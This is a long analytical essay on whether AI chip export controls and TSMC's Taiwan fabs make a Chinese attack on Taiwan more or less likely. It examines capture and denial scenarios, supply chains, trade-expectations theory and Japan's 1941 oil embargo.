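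The allies already disagree about export controls. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" in December 2026 and that the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, has voiced serious concerns. In 1982, according to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew its sanctions a few months later.

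Current disputes over export controls are a poor guide to what the allies would do after an invasion. The Dutch object to Washington making the decision for them, but they have restricted ASML's exports themselves since 2019. The allies also imposed heavy sanctions on Russia in 2022, at great cost to their own economies. Pham and Scholten are more worried about the long run, because American tariffs and threats have made European governments question whether to follow Washington on chips at all.

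If only one country broke with the cutoff, that wouldn't be enough for normal production. Dutch parts would keep the EUV machines running, but China would still need Japanese resist and South Korean memory. For AI chips, South Korea would be the most valuable country to win over, since memory would limit China's output first. SK hynix and Samsung would want to sell, but Samsung is also TSMC's main rival in advanced chips and would profit if TSMC's fabs stayed idle. The Diplomat said in 2020 that South Korea might see losing its Taiwanese competition as in its interest.

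### What the attack would cost

China's own fabs would probably lose their foreign suppliers too. The Diplomat expected those suppliers to cut off SMIC along with a captured TSMC. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had $19 billion of revenue from China in 2025, and ASML earned about 30% of its revenue there, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's share was roughly €10 billion, so the four companies together sold China nearly $30 billion of machines, parts and servicing that year.

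Losing servicing may hurt Chinese fabs for longer than losing new machines, partly because outside firms could struggle to replace the toolmakers' proprietary software and settings, according to TrendForce. Without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the affected machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop suddenly, because most of the engineers who service their machines are Chinese and would stay. It considers parts the bigger problem, though Chinese firms such as RSLaser could replace some of the lasers in DUV machines.

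The damage would reach well beyond AI, because the mainland uses the same kinds of machines to make about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics.

Wider sanctions and the war itself would cost far more. McCallion cites an internal Chinese report which found that sanctions like those on Russia could cost the world economy $2.6 trillion, even if the United States didn't fight. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that a year of severe war between the United States and China would reduce China's output by 25% to 35% and America's by 5% to 10%.

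Under the partial controls of December 2026, an attack on Taiwan would probably reduce China's access to AI chips for at least the first year or two. Chinese companies could quickly lose the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents they rent abroad and much of the smuggled supply, and Huawei's production would start to fall as SMIC's machines wore out. The captured 7 nm lines would replace only part of these losses, and the EUV lines could add much more only when China had more memory. A large stock of finished chips could cover the early losses, but it would be a one-time supply.

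After a full cutoff, China would already have lost its rented chips, imported machines and servicing, so even a few working EUV lines in captured fabs would add to its computing power. The remaining drawbacks of seizing the fabs would be the war, wider sanctions and the risk that American missiles would destroy them after China repaired them.

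## Invading to deny chips to the United States

If a war ruined TSMC's factories, China would gain no chips, but the United States would lose most of its supply of new ones. Taking chips away from a rival without gaining any is called denial. It wouldn't restore China's access. It would slow down the country that is ahead. (American proposals to bomb the factories before China could use them follow the same logic in reverse.)

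Denying chips to the United States would require much less than capturing working factories, because China wouldn't need the machines to survive, the engineers to cooperate, or Japanese companies to sell it photoresist. Even a failed invasion would probably stop the factories, and China might not have to land troops at all. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, points out that missiles could easily destroy the factories. Thompson quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so the shortage would probably last at least that long.

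### Four premises

The fullest argument that China might attack for this reason comes from Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. The "silicon shield" is the idea that dependence on Taiwan's chip factories protects the island from attack. Powers-Riggs, of CSIS, and Bresnick, of Georgetown University, think the factories could instead attract an attack. Their argument has four premises:

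1. Chinese leaders come to see leadership in AI as decisive.
2. America's lead depends on chips from Taiwan.
3. Export controls have already cut China off from those chips, so it would lose little if they disappeared.
4. The opportunity is shrinking, because TSMC is moving production to the United States.

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from Washington. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that neither country could risk the other gaining a decisive advantage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick admit that outsiders don't know whether Xi expects artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) to arrive soon. They think Beijing may be betting that it is overhyped, since China seems to be concentrating on uses such as robotics. They worry that Chinese leaders could change their minds if American labs pulled well ahead.

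Beijing's behaviour in 2026 suggests that it did not fear losing a decisive race within a few years. It kept most of the licensed H200 chips out of the country to protect its own chip industry, and a government with that fear would probably have let them in.

The second premise is sound, because few leading AI chips are made outside Taiwan. American customers provide about 77% of TSMC's revenue, according to UDN's *台積電亞利桑那廠12/4辦擴建典禮 2奈米考慮落腳德州*.

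The third premise is only partly true under the controls of December 2026. Chinese companies still use Nvidia chips that they smuggle in, buy under licence or rent abroad, and TSMC makes most of those chips too. The premise would be much closer to true after a full cutoff.

Thompson made a similar argument in February 2025, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. China used to have good reason to wait, because its military and industrial position improved every year. If the United States were about to develop AI that mattered in war, and China couldn't get the chips to match it, acting sooner would become prudent. Thompson would therefore sell China Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei use TSMC, but ban sales of chipmaking machines, so that China would depend on Taiwan again. The drawback is that China would get much more computing power.

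Powers-Riggs and Bresnick treat denying chips to the United States as an extra reason to attack for a government that already wants Taiwan. They write that Taiwan's status is fundamentally a political issue for Beijing and that political aims will matter most in any decision to attack. They also list reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy and doubts about the army's readiness after its corruption scandals.

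### How denial would change the balance

A simple example shows why a country might want to destroy chips it can't have. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of computing power and China with 14, roughly the present ratio. If the United States adds 60 units a year and China adds 10, after three years they have 280 and 44, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1.

Now suppose that an attack at the start removes 90% of America's additions and none of China's. The United States adds 6 units a year and ends with 118. China still ends with 44, but the ratio is now about 2.7 to 1.

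The United States also keeps its original 100 units, because its existing data centres keep running when new deliveries stop. Its total still grows, but more slowly. The earlier formula for the effects of efficiency roughly converts the computing ratios into a time lag. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a ratio of 6.4 to 1 puts China about 12 months behind, and 2.7 to 1 puts it about 7 months behind. In this example, invading would reduce China's lag by five or six months.

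Assuming steady additions probably understates the effect, since the world's output of AI chips is growing quickly. If both sides' additions grew 2.5-fold each year, the attack would reduce the ratio after three years from 6.1:1 to 1.4:1, and China's delay from 12 months to about 2 months. But China would have to sustain that growth during a war.

China almost certainly couldn't, because an attack would also disrupt its own supply of chips, parts and servicing. The table shows the ratio after three years for different losses on each side, assuming the original steady additions. Without an attack, the ratio would be 6.4 to 1.

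| | China keeps all its additions | China keeps half | China keeps none |
|---|---|---|---|
| US keeps 10% of its additions | 2.7 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 |
| US keeps 30% | 3.5 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

If China lost all its new supply, it would end up further behind than if it had never attacked. The middle column seems more realistic under the partial controls, but it still understates China's losses because the example leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and would quickly lose.

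After a full cutoff, China would have less to lose from an attack. If the cutoff had already reduced China's additions to 3 units a year, America's lead after three years would be about 12 to 1 without an attack. An attack that removed 90% of America's additions and did no further damage to China's would reduce that lead to about 5 to 1. China would still be far behind, but denial would make more sense as a motive than it does now.

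Washington could also concentrate the country's existing chips in one project. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* considers a scenario in which the government gives one leading AI developer its rivals' chips, increasing that developer's computing power 2.5-fold. That figure is an assumption about a fictional company, but it is slightly more than the factor of 2.4 by which the attack shrinks America's total in the example. The leading American project might therefore have as many chips as it would have had in peacetime, though everyone else in the country would have far fewer.

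### How much production has left Taiwan

America's losses would depend on how many chips TSMC and other companies could make outside Taiwan. The estimates below come from Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry (reported by 聯合新聞網), Taiwan's economics ministry (reported in TrendForce's *TSMC’s Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028*, 2026), and Wei (reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*).

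| What the estimate covers | In Taiwan | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All TSMC's capacity, 2026 (the institute) | 86% | 14% |
| Production below 5 nm, 2030 (the ministry) | 85% | 15%, in the US |
| Production below 5 nm, 2036 (the ministry) | 80% | 20%, in the US |
| TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below, once its Arizona plans are complete (Wei, April 2025) | About 70% | About 30%, in Arizona |

A 3 nm fab in Japan would add one or two percentage points to the ministry's figure for the overseas share. SemiAnalysis estimates that Taiwan has more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity and more than 90% of the world's advanced capacity.

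TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. Apple expects Arizona to produce more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*. The second fab should start volume production of 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, and the third should start volume production at 2 nm and below by the end of the decade. Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December 2026. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). It is also considering a $22.6 billion fab in Texas, where a property tax break would be a deciding factor, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion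 in US chipmaking push* (2026).

But TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it has 13 fabs and packaging plants in development, compared with five or six abroad, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants 40% of leading-edge production in the United States before the administration leaves office. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called moving 40% of the island's capacity there "impossible", according to Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15% of TSMC's advanced production to have moved by the end of Trump's term.

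These forecasts weaken the fourth premise. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, an industry newsletter, agrees with Powers-Riggs and Bresnick that China's opportunity to deny chips to the United States "diminishes daily" as the Arizona fabs improve. But the ministry's figures imply a very slow decline. An attack in 2036 would still stop 80% of production below 5 nm, compared with 85% in 2030, so Beijing would have little reason to hurry. The real decline may be faster, because Taiwan's government has an interest in making the island look irreplaceable and its forecast predates TSMC's announcement of four more Arizona fabs in July 2026.

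A small American share of TSMC's advanced capacity could also make a larger share of the usual number of AI chips. In an emergency, Washington could press TSMC to use its Arizona lines for AI chips instead of phone chips. If AI chips normally took half of TSMC's advanced capacity, 15% of that capacity could make 30% of the usual number, as in the second row of the earlier table.

Packaging is the weak point in that plan. In January 2026, Thompson noted that chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. In June, TSMC and the packaging company Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026). But in October, Wei said that TSMC was still evaluating its own US packaging capacity and couldn't meet packaging demand even with Taiwan's plants, the Taiwanese news site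 NOWnews reported. TSMC is also leading development of another packaging cluster in southern Taiwan, whose infrastructure should be complete by 2031 (Qin and Yang, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*).

If an attack came in 2027, the United States might therefore have processors from Arizona and memory from South Korea but few places to package them together. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that the United States could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, and packaging is the best reason to think they were right. In June 2026, The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* reported, quoting The Economist, a growing consensus that a full-scale attack within 18 months was unlikely, and fears of one later in the decade or early in the next. By then, Arizona should have at least two more fabs and probably some packaging.

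Samsung and Intel would also keep producing. By the institute's figures, Samsung has 82% of its capacity in South Korea and Intel has 61% of its in the United States. They couldn't quickly take over TSMC's orders, because getting a chip to work on another company's process takes years, according to Thompson, so they would help more in a long shortage than in a short one.

### Would China be left with a third of the world's chipmaking?

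Claus Aasholm, a semiconductor analyst, has suggested that China might benefit from destroying the chip industry in Taiwan "and beyond". Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* puts Taiwan's share of the world's chipmaking capacity at 22%, South Korea's at 28% and China's at 12%. It says China's share would jump to about a third if Taiwan's and South Korea's capacity disappeared.

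The arithmetic is wrong. Removing 22% and 28% of the world's capacity leaves 50%, so China's 12% would become 24% of what remained, not a third. For destruction alone to raise China's share to a third, the world would have to lose 64% of its capacity. China could also reach a third later by building more fabs.

A share of total capacity is also a poor measure of AI chip capacity, because the total includes fabs that make simple chips for washing machines as well as those that make Nvidia's processors. China would have 24% of the surviving capacity but could not make anything denser than SMIC's 7 nm-class chips.

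The claim is more plausible for older chips. Thompson argues that the United States would find TSMC's older chips harder to replace than its advanced ones, because Intel is only a few years behind TSMC on advanced chips but abandoned its older fabs long ago. China has been adding capacity to make these older chips. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, American makers of cars and appliances might have to buy from China, which would give Beijing a new way to pressure the United States.

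Destroying South Korea's industry would also hurt American AI more than the 28% figure suggests, because South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory. But China would have to attack a second country, one that American forces are committed to defend. In *What if China doesn't want TSMC's factories* (2024), Aasholm doesn't predict any of this, claims no expertise in geopolitics, and reports no sign that such an attack is coming.

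### What the war would cost

Denial appeals to a country that cares about its relative position, so it is fair to judge the war by how it would change China's position relative to the United States. At the midpoint of RAND's estimates for a year of severe war, China's economy would shrink by about a quarter relative to America's. The loss of Taiwan's chips alone would probably reduce China's output by a larger share than America's. China would be accepting these losses to slow American AI by some months, and it might not achieve even that if its own chip supply collapsed.

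Chinese leaders might still invade if they believed that American AI was about to leave them permanently defenceless, because delaying it by even a few months could then seem worth almost any loss. But they would have to be confident that the United States couldn't develop such AI with its existing data centres, which an attack on Taiwan would leave intact.

Denial is also a poor reason to choose an invasion over missiles. If Beijing only wanted to stop the chips, it could destroy the fabs and their power supply without sending an army across the strait. It would face many of the same sanctions but risk far fewer troops. If it wanted to govern Taiwan, it would have good reason to keep the island's largest industry working. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think a single attack could achieve both aims, but the two call for different treatment of the factories.

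## Whether a chip cutoff makes an attack on Taiwan more likely

If China went to war over Taiwan, it would lose whatever it still gets from the island's factories and from foreign suppliers to Chinese companies. A chip cutoff takes much of that away beforehand, so China has less to lose by attacking. Some critics conclude that chip controls make war more likely. Supporters of the controls reply that a China with plenty of AI chips would be more dangerous, and other analysts doubt that chips have much influence on Beijing's plans for Taiwan.

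### Whose dependence protects Taiwan

The silicon shield combines the claim that China won't attack Taiwan because China's economy needs the island's chips with the claim that the United States and its partners will defend Taiwan because their economies need them. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) credits the idea to the journalist Craig Addison and explains it as the second claim.

A cutoff makes China less dependent on Taiwan's chips, but the United States still depends on them, and the Arizona fabs will reduce that dependence only slightly this decade. If Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack mainly by giving the United States a reason to fight, a cutoff does little to weaken that deterrent.

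China's dependence has also fallen less than the figures for AI chips suggest. CFR's *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* put China's chip imports from all sources at more than $400 billion a year around the time of the first broad controls. Most chips are ordinary ones for phones, cars and appliances, and a cutoff of advanced chips would leave much of that trade in place. By the 2022 industry estimate, losing Taiwan's chips would have hurt China's economy more than America's. The AI boom has since raised America's stake, but China would still lose a great deal if Taiwan's factories stopped.

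McCallion thinks faith in the "silicon shield" has probably kept Taiwan's defence spending low and left the island less prepared for an attack.

### Trade and the expectation of trade

The traditional argument is that trade prevents war by making it expensive. According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, realist scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin argued instead that dependence makes countries vulnerable, which leads to conflict.

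Statistical studies of trade and war offer some support for both sides. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) describes a study of 1870 to 1938 which found that low or moderate economic interdependence could be associated with fewer conflicts, and high interdependence with more. Another study, of 1950 to 2000, found that two countries were less likely to clash if they traded more with each other, but more likely to if one of them traded more with other countries. If that pattern held, a cutoff that moved China's chip trade away from Taiwan would raise the risk of war. But these are only correlations, and bad relations may themselves reduce trade.

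The political scientist Dale Copeland's trade-expectations theory could reconcile the two arguments. As Pham and Scholten summarise it, trade restrains a country only while its leaders expect to keep their access to markets and resources. A heavily dependent country that expects to lose its access may go to war.

A simple formula shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose that China attacks if

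p × V > W + T

where p is its chance of winning, V is the value it places on controlling Taiwan, W is the cost of the war itself, and T is the value of the future trade that war would end. If that trade is worth 1 unit a year, and each year there is a chance q that it continues into the next, then T = q / (1 − q). With illustrative values of 100 for V and 50 for W:

| Chance each year that trade continues | Value of future trade (T) | Chance of winning that would justify an attack |
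|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 59% |
| 50% | 1 | 51% |
| None, after a permanent cutoff | 0 | 50% |

Most of the restraint disappears in the second row, while China is still buying chips, so the cutoff itself removes little more. China is already in roughly that position with Nvidia's chips, since Washington has ended three rounds of legal sales.

China still buys chipmaking machines in large numbers, and its chipmakers plan around that supply. In a full cutoff, the end of machine sales would therefore probably remove more of China's incentive not to attack Taiwan than the end of chip sales would.

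The formula also suggests that an open-ended cutoff is riskier than one Beijing thinks it can negotiate an end to. The chance of a deal would keep T above zero even while nothing was being shipped, because a war would destroy that chance.

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) reaches a related result using a model in which rival countries negotiate to keep a dispute from becoming a war. It finds that decoupling from China could bring geopolitical benefits but could also raise the risk of escalation by weakening the incentives for restraint. The model takes disputes as given, so it can't show whether a cutoff would provoke one.

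### Japan's oil in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States and its allies in 1941 is the usual historical warning against a cutoff. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets, which soon ended the oil sales. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also imposed restrictions.

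Japan had stored enough oil for perhaps two years of war, and every month of waiting used up fuel that its navy would need. The Americans wanted it to withdraw from China, but its leaders refused. In December 1941 it attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded South-East Asia. By March 1942 it had taken the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, which had the richest oil fields in the region.

This fits Copeland's theory well. Japan depended heavily on imported oil and had lost hope of buying more on terms it would accept. T in the formula had fallen below zero, because peace under the embargo meant a slow loss of military power. But the embargo was itself a response to Japan's expansion by force. It may have affected when and whom Japan attacked more than whether Japan kept conquering its neighbours.

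The conquest did produce oil. The retreating Allies had wrecked many wells and refineries, but Japanese crews repaired enough to bring output to about 40% of its 1940 level in 1942 and about three quarters in 1943. Much less reached Japan, because its forces in the region used some and it never had enough tankers to ship the rest. Deliveries peaked in 1943 at about 15 million barrels, some 40% of what Japan had imported in 1940. American submarines then sank tankers faster than Japan could replace them. Deliveries fell by about two thirds in 1944 and almost stopped in 1945.

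Pham and Scholten use Japan's case mainly as a contrast. Japan could pump oil from a field it held using its own engineers. TSMC's factories need a constant supply of foreign parts, materials and servicing, so China couldn't gain their normal output by occupying them.

China's transport problem would also differ from Japan's, which was getting a bulky product home. China could fly finished chips out of Taiwan in a few aircraft, if the airports were usable, but it would have trouble getting chemicals and machine parts in.

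The biggest difference is that waiting would harm China less than it harmed Japan. Japan's fleet couldn't sail without oil, but China's armed forces could fight for a long time without new AI chips, since military equipment typically doesn't use the most advanced ones, as John Lee and Jan-Peter Kleinhans noted in The Diplomat. Waiting also gives China time to build its own chipmaking machines, whereas Japan had no comparable way to replace its oil. Under a full cutoff, China's imported machines would wear out over time, which would hurt its chip industry but not its ability to invade.

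Even if an invader couldn't run TSMC's factories, that might not deter an attack. Japan went to war for oil that it then couldn't bring home in sufficient quantity. Leaders act on what they expect to gain, and if Chinese leaders wrongly believed they could run the factories, they would discover their mistake too late for it to deter them.

### Thompson's case for making China dependent again

Ben Thompson of Stratechery has made the best-known argument that the chip controls endanger Taiwan. He first raised it in May 2020, when Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, and developed it in *Chips and China* after the broad controls of October 2022. He argued that China had a good reason to leave TSMC alone while it needed the company's best chips, but that TSMC became much less useful to China once it could no longer buy them. Thompson still thought war unlikely, because the American and Chinese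 economies were so closely connected that a conflict would ruin both.

ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law and economics research centre, distinguishes an immediate effect of the controls from a slower one. As soon as a ban begins, Chinese companies that can't buy from TSMC lose nothing further if a war stops its production. The controls also push China to build its own advanced factories, which takes years. If it succeeds, Washington may not be able to restore China's old dependence even by lifting every restriction.

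For this reason, Thompson proposed on Stratechery in February 2025 that the US sell China the best chips but not the machines to make them. Closing the loopholes in the machine ban would leave SMIC further behind, so Chinese companies would have to rely on Taiwan. To reduce America's exposure, the government would subsidise American factories for older chips and pay for more advanced production at Intel.

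Thompson admits that this would "unleash" China in AI and might speed up the development of rival Chinese toolmakers. Part of Thompson's reply is that DeepSeek's success had already cast doubt on whether anyone could cut China off from AI. That is a fair point about individual models, but it is weaker about quantity, because the controls still limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run.

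A more basic problem is that Beijing would have to trust the proposal. Chinese companies would come to depend on TSMC while Washington kept the power to stop the orders, and the tighter machine ban would be a constant reminder that it might. In Copeland's theory, the risk of war rises when a country depends heavily on foreign supplies and has little confidence that they will continue, as Japan did before July 1941.

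In 2026 the US licensed Nvidia's H200 for sale to China, which was a small test of whether restoring access would make China dependent on US chips again. Beijing kept most of the chips out, partly to avoid that dependence. It might have responded differently to an offer of Nvidia's best chips and unrestricted access to TSMC, but the episode suggests that China's dependence is much easier to end than to rebuild.

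### The suppliers behind TSMC

Pham and Scholten agree that trade can deter China, but they think the deterrent comes from TSMC's suppliers. If TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the factories and immediately lead the industry. They argue that Taiwan is protected because the factories need machines, software and chemicals from half a dozen other countries. They call this arrangement the "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together.

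The kind of goods a country trades therefore matters more than the amount. Russia sold Europe a lot of oil and gas before 2022, but this trade didn't stop it from invading Ukraine, because it could redirect its exports with manageable disruption. Pham and Scholten think a country that sells $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics is safer than one that sells $10 billion of ordinary steel.

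*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), a peer-reviewed study, covers all international crises and whether they escalated. A 2023 conference version with the same title adds a new variable to older research, "internationally sourced inputs of traded goods". This variable captures differences that trade totals miss, since two pairs of countries may trade the same amount while one pair's goods need far more parts and materials from elsewhere.

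The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers sort cases by the conditions present in each, such as heavy trade or a history of rivalry, and look for combinations that regularly occur with the outcome. It concludes that complex supply chains generally promote peace and that bringing production home can unintentionally undermine it. The method doesn't estimate an effect size, so it can't show how much a given amount of supply-chain trade lowers the risk of war.

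The study also uses a sample of crises, which can show which ones escalated but not how many trade prevented from starting. Countries that share complex supply chains tend to be rich, and many are allies, so they might have avoided war anyway. The study's account of the chip industry illustrates how trade could deter a war over Taiwan, which makes the theory plausible there but doesn't test it.

Pham and Scholten think broad controls gradually weaken the deterrent by forcing China to replace foreign suppliers in peacetime. Each replacement reduces the harm a later war would do to China. McKinney and Harris had made a similar point about using up economic weapons too early. Pham and Scholten also criticise Washington for changing the rules so often that the controls don't reliably gain time either. They would limit controls to technologies with direct military uses, attach expiry dates, and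 say what China must do to have the controls lifted.

Their argument covers two deterrents to an attack on Taiwan, which a full cutoff would affect differently. The first is that China's own fabs would lose their foreign machines and servicing if China attacked. A full cutoff would remove this deterrent immediately, because it would impose that loss before any attack. The second is that captured TSMC factories would stop working. This deterrent would last until China could make the missing inputs itself, which would probably take into the late 2030s for EUV machines.

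Pham and Scholten write that the network still deters an attack as long as China needs ASML's machines. That seems right for any factories China captured in Taiwan. For China's own fabs, that need deters an attack only if the supplier is still selling China something or might sell to it again.

They acknowledge that their argument assumes the danger of war is spread fairly evenly over the coming years and decades. They accept that if it were concentrated in the next few years, some analysts would prefer the technological lead that controls bring now.

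They also worry that the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan if it could make all its own chips. They oppose attempts to rebuild the whole supply chain in the United States, but they don't object to TSMC's Arizona plants, which still depend on suppliers in allied countries.

### Whether chips would decide it

Many specialists think both sides of this argument exaggerate the importance of chips. Lee and Kleinhans argued in December 2020 that invasion was probably last on Beijing's list of ways to deal with Taiwan. Beijing's long-term strategy relied on China's economic pull and its influence within Taiwanese society. They expected it to invade only in the narrow range of circumstances where the immediate political stakes outweighed the military risks. Capturing TSMC wouldn't help China become technologically independent, because TSMC itself depends on foreign technology.

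CFR also sees politics as a stronger motive than chips, and expects that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that Chinese leaders call unification a "historical mission that we must fulfil" and refuse to rule out force. Interviewed in CFR's *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, the historian Chris Miller doubts the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack, because Russia ruined the future of its own gas industry for geopolitical gain.

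The timing of China's military drills supports this view. In August 2022, two months before the broad chip controls, China held what were then its largest exercises around Taiwan, after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. It held large drills again in May 2024, days after Taiwan inaugurated a new president. Neither the October 2022 controls nor their extension a year later led to exercises on that scale. But drills are a way to show anger, and a government might weigh an actual war differently.

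These writers think V and W in the formula are enormous compared with T. If both were five times as large as in the earlier example, a permanent cutoff would lower the chance of winning needed to justify an attack from about 52% to 50%, instead of from 59% to 50%. The cutoff would still make an attack easier to justify, but Beijing's estimate of its military chances is surely too rough for two percentage points to matter.

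Lee and Kleinhans, writing before the 2022 export controls, expected Beijing not to risk attacking Taiwan, partly because Chinese industries needed to keep foreign supplies open. A full cutoff would remove that reason for caution, but their main argument, about politics and military risk, doesn't depend on it.

McCallion also considers Taiwan's chips a weak reason to invade and a weak deterrent. McCallion worries more that American efforts to deter China, such as military build-ups, could persuade it to attack before its chances got worse. If Chinese leaders saw a chip cutoff as part of a plan to hold China down permanently, it could add to their fear that waiting would hurt their chances, even if none of them cared about TSMC's factories.

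### The case that controls reduce the danger

Supporters of controls focus on p, China's chance of winning. According to ICLE's summary, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and give the country that had it a large military advantage. Chips would be needed both to train such systems and to run them in large numbers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom ICLE quotes, stresses the need for chips to run them, arguing that even if China copied the best models, the controls would leave it able to run far fewer of them.

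This argument is stronger if Lee and Kleinhans are right that Beijing weighs political stakes against military risks and that chips matter little. In the first version of the example, a permanent cutoff lowers the chance of winning that China would need before attacking by nine percentage points. The cutoff would reduce the overall danger only if it also kept China's actual chance of winning more than nine points lower than it would otherwise be. In the second version, two points would be enough. So people who think chips do little to deter an attack should find it easier to accept the controls, provided that AI chips make a real difference to the Chinese armed forces.

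It isn't clear that a chip cutoff would weaken China's armed forces much. Even after a full cutoff, China's existing chips would be enough to train a large model for military use, and Beijing could give the army priority for the remaining chips. The outcomes of the CSIS war games depended on anti-ship missiles, landing ships and American bases in Japan, and China can build missiles and ships without advanced AI chips. AI could still help it find ships, direct swarms of drones or break into enemy networks, and those uses may need many chips running at once. Pham and Scholten accept that advanced chips support autonomous weapons and military command systems.

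Controls could also provoke an attack if China fell so far behind that it wanted to deny Taiwan's chips to the United States. Supporters of controls have to hope that China falls far enough behind to doubt it could win a war, but not so far or so fast that it sees war as its last chance.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. ICLE quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that China will win in the long run because of the restrictions, unless AI "does something in the short-term". Timing also matters for the risk of war. Controls immediately limit the number of chips China's forces can use, while the erosion that Pham and Scholten describe takes a decade or more. Controls therefore look better if the danger is greatest in the next few years than if it lasts into the late 2030s.

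A full cutoff would probably make an attack somewhat more likely, because the US and its allies could no longer deter one by threatening to cut off supplies to China's own fabs. The partial controls weaken deterrence less, because China still has machines, parts and older chips to lose. Even a full cutoff is unlikely to be the main cause of an attack. The risk would be greatest if Beijing believed that the cutoff was permanent, that its forces could win, and that peaceful unification was no longer possible, and only the first of these beliefs is mainly about chips.

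### What would tell these views apart

The MATCH Act could provide the best test so far. If Congress passes it by the end of 2026, China will have most of 2027 to prepare before the new limits on machines begin. Trade-expectations theory predicts that China would prepare more seriously for war as that date approached, even if nothing changed in Taiwanese politics. It might store more fuel and food, move its reserves out of reach of sanctions, or practise loading troops onto civilian ferries. If Lee and Kleinhans are right, little would change without a political trigger. Stockpiling alone would be ambiguous, since a government that expected only more sanctions would also stockpile. Preparations to move troops would be much stronger evidence that China was preparing for war.

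Beijing's requests in negotiations also fit the political explanation better. If chips weighed heavily in its thinking about Taiwan, it should be willing to give up a lot for them. But in November 2026 its commerce ministry was asking for tariff cuts while Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan's status. Alternatively, China may have concluded that Washington's promises about chips are unreliable.

Thompson's proposal would fail its own test if Chinese companies bought few of the better chips Washington offered, or if they bought them but Beijing spent just as much on domestic replacements. It would pass if Huawei moved its orders from SMIC to TSMC and Beijing let SMIC's expansion slow.

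The case for controls depends on whether a shortage of chips is holding back the Chinese armed forces. Evidence of this would include military laboratories competing with companies for Nvidia chips, or officials blaming delays to drone and targeting programmes on a lack of computing power. If those programmes kept to schedule through a full cutoff, the controls would remove a reason for China not to attack Taiwan without weakening its forces.
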